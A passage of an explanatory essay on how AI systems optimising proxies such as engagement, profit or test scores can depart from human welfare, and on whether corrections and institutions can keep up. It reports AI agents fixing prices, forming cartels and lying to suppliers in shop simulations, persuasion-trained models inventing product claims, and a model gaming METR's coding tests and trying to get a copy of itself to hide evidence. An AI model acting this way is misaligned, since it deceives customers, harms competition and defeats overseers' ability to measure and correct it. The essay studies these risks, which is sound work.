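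The society with 2 units each of happiness and beauty satisfies Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance. The country that starts at *x* = 20 satisfies both, because its welfare is 13.4 now and would be 10 with no care. Neth's argument requires that people can say which outcomes are better than others, that resources are limited, and that the agent can always raise the proxy by taking from what the proxy omits. It doesn't require an infinite loss or an exact scale of welfare.

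He also suggests a way to decide whether a better measure is worth the sacrifice. In the illustration, pursuing GDP as far as possible leaves welfare 4.1 units below its best possible level, so a government that would otherwise do this should be willing to give up as much as 4.1 units to find and pursue the true goal instead.

Neth's results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm begins. His model also assumes that the optimizer causes every change in the world. Neth notes that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure, and may have done so with GDP, but he thinks it would be unwise to count on that.

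### Can people update the proxy in time?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then change the proxy or switch the system off. They prove that this can guarantee steady improvement. Their proof is the closest thing in this literature to a formal version of the sceptics' claim that corrective mechanisms keep proxies in check.

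At each review, the designer works out which attributes currently add the most welfare for the resources they use, and puts those in the proxy. At *x* = 20 in the illustration, an extra unit of paid work adds about twice as much welfare as an extra unit of care, so GDP is a good target. At *x* = 50 the two add the same amount, so a government should stop pushing GDP. Near any starting point where some attributes matter more than others, raising a well-chosen proxy also raises welfare. If the system cannot move far from that point before the next review, welfare rises in every interval.

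The guarantee holds only if the system doesn't waste resources, for example by destroying a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score. If it might do that, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. The system also must not interfere with the designer's ability to change the proxy, as Christiano's police force does when it suppresses complaints. Finally, it must change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react.

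In the illustration, a faster system does more harm before anyone reviews the results. Suppose the country starts at *x* = 50, the best division, and an AI system raises *x* for four steps before a review. If the system moves 1 unit a step, it reaches *x* = 54, and welfare falls from 14.14 to 14.13. If it moves 10 units a step, it reaches *x* = 90, and welfare falls to 12.6.

The faster system moves ten times as far but does about 130 times as much damage, because a small departure from the best division barely reduces welfare, and each further unit reduces it more than the last. If people reviewed the fast system after every step, they would find it at *x* = 60, with welfare still at 14.07. To keep the loss as small as the slow system's, they would have to review it ten times as often as usual, before it finished half a step. If they instead waited one step longer than usual, it would reach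 *x* = 100, where welfare is 10 under the square-root formula and the loss is ruinous under the logarithmic one.

A review also has to reach the right conclusion. Another NeurIPS referee objected that a designer who knows which attributes matter most must already know the true goal, and could simply give that to the system. Neth makes the same criticism. He prefers a more modest method, in which people optimize a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know only whether welfare is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late and a decline may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster.

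Stopping before any harm appears avoids this difficulty but usually gives up some gains. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that when an AI system optimizes a proxy, the true reward commonly rises and then falls. If designers can put a limit on how far the proxy differs from the goal, they can calculate a stopping point that is safe for every goal within that limit, but for most of those goals, continuing would have brought further gains. Friction in an economy likewise gives up some benefits to avoid a harm that might never have come.

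Another option is to require the system to keep everything the proxy omits unchanged. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But a referee pointed out that the world changes by itself, so if the proxy omitted the height of a growing tree, the system would have to keep cutting it back.

Limiting what a system can do may be more practical than perfecting its proxy. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy will improve on the present, however little information people can supply. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". If it applies to economies, profit and GDP could have served people well, as the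 sceptics say, and still be dangerous targets for far more capable systems, as Christiano argues.

None of these models shows whether real losses have a limit. A society choosing between outcomes that were sure to happen could not discover which of the illustration's two formulas describes it, because both rank every outcome identically. The difference would matter only when the society had to decide how much risk of an extreme outcome to accept, and it would need to know by then which formula applied.

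The models also don't address whether faster agents will bring faster review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the interval between reviews as fixed, but people could use AI to read complaints, audit accounts and test products more quickly. That would help more with harm that is already visible to anyone who looks than with harm that takes years to appear, as with leaded petrol.

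## What happens when AI systems pursue business metrics?

Companies were using software to raise business metrics long before anyone had a language model run a shop. Social media firms did it on the largest scale. Their systems predict which posts a user will respond to and show those first. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, such as retweeting a post, replying to it or staying on it for at least two minutes. Such responses are called engagement. Engagement is a proxy for what people want to see, and a company that sells advertisements also has its own reasons to want more of it.

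### Social media feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this proxy by asking users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

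Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would fall at about the 52nd percentile of the chronological ones. But people rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets, which corresponds to about the 43rd percentile. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. After reading the algorithm's selection, people felt worse about their political opponents.

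Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The proxy therefore rose, while users' own assessment barely changed overall and got worse for politics. This is a partial and fairly mild proxy failure, well short of the drift to extreme views that Stuart Russell blames on such algorithms.

A platform could try to fix this by ranking tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What users say they want is a better proxy for their satisfaction, but it may be a poor proxy for how well the public understands its political opponents.

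The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds and found no significant effect on their hostility to the other side over up to three months. But such an experiment can't detect whether ranking has changed what everyone writes. If people learn to write angrier posts because those get seen, the chronological feed becomes angrier too, and comparing the two feeds understates the harm.

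### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

A language model has more ways to raise the metric than a ranking algorithm does, because it can write new posts, while a ranking algorithm can only choose among existing ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles.

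For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions, and another language model played an audience of 20 people who each chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A third model then compared each text with its source and flagged misleading claims, and people checked the flags for accuracy.

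The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
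| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case described its "soft and flexible silicone material", but there was no mention of silicone in the product description.

The increases look larger in the paper's abstract, which gives them as percentages of low starting rates. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The abstract also pairs that rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales increase came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

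Deception was also only loosely connected to success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more persuasive, while Llama's social media posts won more readers and contained less disinformation. Some of the falsehoods may therefore have been a by-product of training that didn't improve the score. A developer could remove such falsehoods without losing sales.

El and Zou tested one case with human participants, and the gain in persuasion carried over. Participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

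However, neither the simulated customers nor the human ones received the product. Someone who buys a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, but the seller in the experiment faced no penalty for inventing the detail, so the study shows what a little optimization pressure does before any corrective mechanism acts. The study also has no human baseline for deception, because El and Zou did not put copywriters through the same contest and count their exaggerations.

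### Shops run by AI agents

Simulated shops give an AI system more freedom than a writing contest does. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built one of the best known. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether a model could stay coherent while running a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each task was simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over time.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent, and scores each model by its average over five runs. The agent starts with $500 and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. Claude Opus 5 later set a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test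 Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

An agent that runs one machine well may not be able to run a larger business. *AutoVend* (2026) gave agents 20 machines in different places, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules.

#### Lies and cartels

Several of the agents also behaved badly in pursuit of profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, showed none of the deception but still fixed prices, in one case agreeing with competitors to raise the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

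The next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse still. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally prone models would show a gap at least this wide by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. Early in one run, it ruled out price-fixing in its written reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

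Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offence rather than how much harm it would do. If so, this is a problem for the sceptics' fourth premise, because corrective mechanisms rely on detection.

In July 2026 Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Japanese-language site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After dropping a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing for a week while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they charged the retail prices it chose.

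#### Did the misconduct pay?

Cheating did not reliably raise profits. In the competitive version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted no invitations to collude across five runs, and it finished ahead of Fable 5, which issued all the invitations. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and also finished ahead of Fable 5.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, probably for reasons other than its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted from suppliers.

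These results partly support the sceptics. If deception earns little, pressure to raise profit does not strongly favour it. But Andon Labs tested models that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained for general use. It told them to make money, without training them on the profits. Outcome-based training could find the cases in which lying increases profit and make those lies more frequent.

#### Simulations and real customers

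The agents sometimes mention in their reasoning that the customers are not real. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". People who would never rob a shop do so in video games, so it would be unfair to treat every simulated offence as a prediction of real behaviour. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that AI models distinguish tests from real business as reliably as people distinguish games from life.

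How a model is judged also depends on the test. Days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic's own assessment found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models.

Whether cartels in 9 of 12 runs is a lot depends partly on how many human players would form them if they had the same instructions and knew that only their final balance counted. Many of them might collude too.

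AI agents running real shops have so far failed in a different way, by letting customers exploit them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, in which a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into giving discounts. Futurism describes a similar AI-run kiosk in the Wall Street Journal newsroom that also failed financially. Both experiments used older models, and the customers knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed testing it.

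### Prices set by software

Many firms already let software set their prices, which can weaken competition even if the firms never agree on prices. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Fuel costs each of them €1.50 a litre, and drivers buy 1,000 litres a day from whichever is cheaper, or half from each if the prices are equal. If both charge €1.70, each makes €100 a day. A station that cuts its price to €1.69 sells all 1,000 litres and makes €190 a day until its rival responds. Suppose the rival starts a price war that leaves both with no profit for the rest of the month.

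A station that keeps its price high makes €3,000 over 30 days. One that cuts its price makes €190 for each day its rival takes to respond, so cutting is more profitable only if the rival takes at least 16 days. If the rival's manager checks prices once a month, the cut is worthwhile and drivers get cheaper fuel. If software responds within an hour, the cut earns less than €8. The manager's slow response was protecting customers by making it profitable to undercut.

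The best field evidence comes from Germany, where Stephanie Assad and three other economists studied petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, which is the study's main weakness. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted, and only after about a year, which suggests that the software had learned not to compete. The stations' own earlier pricing provides a rough human baseline.

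*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. Language models avoid these barriers because they can follow written instructions from the start. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Concern about starting a price war seems to have contributed.

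*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found something similar in simulated markets for several goods, where sellers choose how much to supply. The agents divided the markets among themselves, so each agent faced less competition.

Fish and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. A firm could therefore probably find wording that keeps its prices competitive, but it has little reason to look. A firm that tries many versions of its instructions and keeps the most profitable may unintentionally end up with one that leads to collusion.

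#### The RealPage settlement

The US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that the software relied on private information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent decreases. RealPage also hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when it sets rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that kept rents from falling, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). That July, the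 court entered a final judgment by consent against LivCor, one of the landlords (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

The settlement forced RealPage to change its software, whereas Wells Fargo's regulators failed for years to force change at the bank. How much the software changed is disputed. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* objected that the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing".

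The terms also deal mainly with private data and features that align prices. The agents in the language-model experiments reached high prices on their own, without either. A regulator who found such agents in a real market would have no meeting or shared database to cite as evidence.

Human managers were fixing prices long before they had software, and human managers attended RealPage's meetings, so none of this means that AI systems have worse motives than people. But members of a human cartel have to talk to each other to keep it going, and any of them can confess, whereas software can raise prices without a conversation, which leaves nobody with anything to confess.

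### Coding output and test scores

Metrics for office work are also becoming easier to raise. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of all the tools they studied, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

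| Measure | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase, and a growing share of them had almost no users.

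They attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, output *Y* depends on code *C* and human work *H*:

1/*Y*³ = ½(1/*C*³ + 1/*H*³)

All three start at 1. If *C* rises to 2.8, to match the 180% increase in commits, while *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26%.

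A manager who judged programmers by their commits would conclude that they had become almost three times as productive. This can happen without anyone cheating. Commits were a rough guide to useful work because they required human effort, but with AI they take little effort. Counting releases would be better, but going by the marketplace figures, even a release seems to be weaker evidence than it used to be that anyone wants the product.

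Reviewers held back much of the extra code, and customers ignored most of the extra apps, so the extra output did little visible harm. This gives the sceptic some support, but the protection came from the human stages, which firms have a strong incentive to automate as well. The study is also limited because it is observational, leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and can measure quality only indirectly.

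#### When the system exploits the test

The developers' inflated commit counts involved no dishonesty, but an AI system can also raise a score by breaking the rules of the task. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found GPT-5.6 Sol doing this when it tested the model in June. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the length of task that the model can complete half the time.

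GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended enormously on how METR counted these attempts:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
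|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. It relied partly on other evidence to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A company that used a similar test to decide whether an AI system could replace a team of programmers would face the same problem, and might not notice the cheating.

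METR notes that the wording of its tasks and instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. Its human baseline measures roughly how long skilled people need for the tasks, not how often they would cheat if they found the hidden tests. The case of the South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers suggests that some would.

METR found it reassuring in one respect that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which might have taught it to hide its intentions there, and had shared its own internal incidents with METR. In some of these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore warns that it could become more worried if future models cheat much less often, because they may only have learned to avoid detection. The number of times a model is caught cheating is itself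 a proxy, and a developer who trains a model to lower that number could get either an honest model or one that hides its cheating.

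## Can the same corrections work when AI does most of the work?

People who discover that a proxy is failing usually try to repair it, as Wells Fargo did when it began tracking whether customers put money into their new accounts. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano expects such repairs to work only for a while. He argues that as AI makes the economy more complicated, people will no longer be able to work out the repairs themselves. They will hand that job to systems that learn by trial and error, which need a score to learn from.

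Suppose a consumer agency has 50 inspectors who can each examine eight sales schemes a day, which is enough to cover the 400 that companies launch daily. If AI sales systems start launching 40,000 a day, the inspectors can examine only 1% of them, so the agency trains an AI system to write rules against manipulative selling. Nobody can measure manipulation directly, so the agency rewards the system for reducing complaints, which are also a proxy. The system may ban some dishonest pitches, but it may also write rules that make complaining harder or push companies towards tricks customers don't notice.

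Christiano grants that the new metric might cover a longer period than the old one, which would help with harms that take years to appear. A sceptic can add that regulators already work this way, with agencies judging inspectors by numbers and auditors judging the agencies. This works when somebody understands a case well enough to see that a number is misleading. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if the work becomes too complicated for anyone to understand that well, even with AI's help.

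In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people would struggle to take work back from AI. They would need somebody else to do it, and they may have no alternative that is nearly as efficient. They may also be unsure whether things are going well until the systems are powerful enough to stop them. He imagined ten bad employees for every human being. His usual picture is a very rich person who gives instructions that never produce results and can't work out whom to hold accountable.

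### Problems that nobody sees

In Ben Garfinkel's example, the developer could improve the cleaning robot because the torn cushions were easy to see. One alignment researcher accepts that this kind of trial and error works in most engineering. Customers find faults, companies have a reason to fix them, and nobody needs a theory of AI safety. The researcher infers that a disaster would probably come from a problem that this process misses.

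In the researcher's main example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers can do this by fixing the faults or by stopping the program from reporting them. Training an AI system on people's ratings has a similar weakness, because it rewards work in which the raters see no faults, even if there are some.

Suppose a system has 100 visible faults, and training on ratings removes 80 and disguises 15. The raters now see five faults and think the system is 95% better. It is really 80% better, which is still a big improvement, but nobody knows about 15 of the 20 faults that remain.

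A critic objected that the researcher treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it can work to varying degrees. The objection seems right, and in this illustration the training did far more good than harm. How much the 15 disguised faults matter depends on how bad the worst one is.

People can also miss a problem because they never think to ask about it. The researcher imagines someone who asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator and shares the plans without asking whether the generator could be turned into a bomb. Asking the system for a list of good questions helps only if people can check its answers. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder would struggle to tell which adviser was right if one said a strange powder would explode and the other said it gave visions.

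This argument seems to prove too much, since companies reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity is still here. The researcher replies that humanity has survived only because it was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century abilities. If so, the survival of modern economies is little evidence of how well they find hidden problems. But the reply explains only why humanity has not gone extinct, so the economic record is still relevant to the gradual decline that Christiano describes.

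### Clarke's five routes to lock-in

Even a problem that everyone can see may be hard to undo. Lock-in means that people can no longer reverse a bad situation, even if they recognize that it is bad. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, notes that Christiano's essay does not fully explain why people would fail to stop in time, and suggests five routes to lock-in. Clarke assumes that AI already runs a very large part of the economy and that developers still can't make it pursue goals that are hard to measure.

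The first route is competition for short-term results. Clarke gives the example of American police departments that use software to predict crime even though it is biased against people of colour. A department with a limited budget and a target for reported crime does better by buying cheap software than by hiring extra staff who think about fairness. A chief who gave up the software would probably report more crime and damage his career.

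Powerful people can also block a correction by influencing the officials who would impose it. Clarke points out that Facebook knew about problems with user data and viral misinformation in the 2016 presidential election, yet spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019, when American regulators were trying to respond.

The third route is honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong. People still argue over whether capitalism is good in the long run, because growth may produce the technology to repair the damage it does, or that damage may become catastrophic first. If AI raised every available measure, people who thought things were going well would have plenty of figures to cite, while those who disagreed would have only a vague feeling that life should be better.

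The fourth problem is dependence. Clarke expects that if researchers showed that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but would not give up electricity. Dependence on AI could go further, because people may lose the skills they would need to replace it. A country where AI systems do the work of doctors and lawyers has little reason to keep paying for medical and law schools.

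Finally, the AI systems may oppose the repair, perhaps by changing people's views. Clarke cites Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms change their users' views. A system with a narrow task might do this only on a small scale. An AI police service that had to minimize complaints by the end of each day would have no use for a long propaganda campaign, but it might offer better protection to people who agreed not to complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into better goals.

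Clarke thinks the first three routes mostly cause delay, while dependence and opposition could make the result permanent. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who replied to the essay, also gave the most weight to those two. But he questioned the policing example, because policing without the software might mean more crime, higher costs and biased human officers. Clarke accepted the point but added that using the software now could make it harder to abandon later versions that do more harm.

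#### The Māori precedent

Clarke looks for precedents in climate change, the spread of farming and the colonization of New Zealand. New Zealand is the closest to Christiano's story. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. The Māori were better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. By 1872 they had a great deal of control over the country's future.

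The case shows that a series of sensible bargains can end in a loss of control that nobody chose. It does not show how often this happens, because Clarke picked three cases in which people failed to turn back. A fair sample would also include leaded petrol, which countries around the world adopted and later abandoned. The British also had plans of their own, so they resemble the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's essay more than a system that merely pursues a bad proxy. Clarke calls the precedents far from decisive.

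He is also unsure whether faster change would help. People might respond sooner to a problem that developed quickly, as they might have if the climate had changed within a few years. But if change is too fast, the first warning may come too late for people to respond.

The outcomes of lock-in that Clarke considers range from gradual human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people repaired the proxies along the way until the proxies captured most of what matters. He takes Christiano to mean something in between, where life improves but human values are only one influence on the future. Someone could therefore accept all five routes and still disagree with Christiano about how much there is to lose.

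### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) agree with the sceptics that economies and governments have served people fairly well. But they argue that votes and consumer choices explain only part of this, and that institutions also served people because they couldn't function without them.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century. Most people have money to buy coffee because somebody needs their work. Governments have also needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights, and helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

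They even apply the argument to beliefs. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear because their communities lose out to others. If AI systems could keep spreading the ideology, its survival would no longer depend on healthy human followers.

AI that can replace human work in general would remove this protection. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20% from taxes on company profits. A general strike quickly cuts off most of its money. If AI does nearly all the work and wages provide only 5% of revenue, the government can ignore a strike. Citizens may keep the same legal rights, but they have lost a way to make the government respect those rights.

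Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not correct another's failures. Voters could ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. They would then grow richer and have more to spend. People might also have more money every year for a long time, as in Christiano's story, while a growing share of the economy served purposes unrelated to them. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people could not afford even necessities.

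History supports the idea that institutions treat people better when they need them, but less clearly than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Plantation owners depended completely on slaves and gave them no influence. Mao's government needed its peasants and still took their grain. Being needed seems to help people only if they can also withhold their work. Conversely, Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one despite its huge oil revenues. Pensioners also do well in many rich countries, perhaps because they vote and have relatives who still work. So rights can outlast the conditions that helped to produce them, although no country has yet stopped needing the work of almost its whole population.

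*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal bargaining model of part of the argument. In it, the gains from trading with humans fall to zero as AI stops depending on them. Humans end up worse off than before AI only if the AI also wants resources they hold, such as land or energy, and can't get enough elsewhere. The paper also acknowledges that laws would protect people if those laws still bound AI after humans had lost their bargaining power, but much of the dispute is about whether laws would do so.

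### Would the owners stay in control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that human wages could vanish but denies that all humans would lose power. It points out that people own the companies, land and computers, so if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to these human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

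Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then takes over all the work and raises output to 1,000. The owners now receive all of it, and people who lived on wages receive nothing. A 10% tax would raise 100 units, as much as the entire economy used to produce, so keeping everyone comfortable would be cheap. But whether that happened would depend on the owners and officials, who would no longer need the people they were supporting.

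The essay therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. It rates scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though developers have solved technical alignment, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is a guess from a set of rough notes. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong also thought concentrated human power was more likely.

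This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would be in control, but it offers little comfort to most people. Voters, customers and employees supply much of the pressure behind regulation and competition. If a few dozen owners and officials could ignore them, those corrections would be much weaker, even though humans remained in charge.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership would protect even the owners. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that before the Industrial Revolution the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These examples show that people can lose influence without anyone taking their property. However, the aristocrats lost influence to other people who were building businesses. An owner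 whose AI systems build the new businesses is in a better position, provided that those systems really are working for him.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People would understand the problem better as it developed, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading. The leaders of a few large countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control themselves. Developers would also set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were fairly trustworthy, they might soon make their successors more trustworthy, and the mild misalignment that the scenario depends on would not last.

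The essay's strongest case for the other side is that customers might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down future dangers. Companies would supply it, and people would adopt beliefs that justified using it. Those who insisted on truthful AI would become a shrinking minority, partly because they would be less eager to start AI companies. People could still respond in time, but fewer and fewer would want to.

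#### Opposition and delegation

Jedlička (2026) complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that slows it. People also act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may organize long before it does.

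There is plenty of historical support for Jedlička's view, but people can oppose a problem without correcting it. Angry people may blame the wrong company or demand a rule that does nothing. Jedlička himself expects that the anticipation of powerful AI could cause major conflict, which might do as much damage as the technology.

The answer also depends on what counts as losing control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people who depend on AI, or delegate decisions to it for a time, have not permanently lost power as long as they can realistically take it back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice has not lost control of his life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, similarly treats deference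 as harmful when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. By these standards, the number of decisions people hand to AI is a poor proxy for how much power they have lost.

### AI as a normal technology

All these scenarios assume that AI takes over most work before institutions can adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades.

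They separate inventing a method from building useful products with it and from getting people to adopt them. Invention can be very fast while adoption is slow. Factory owners had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old and describe an early stage of adoption, so they can't show how long the later stages will take.

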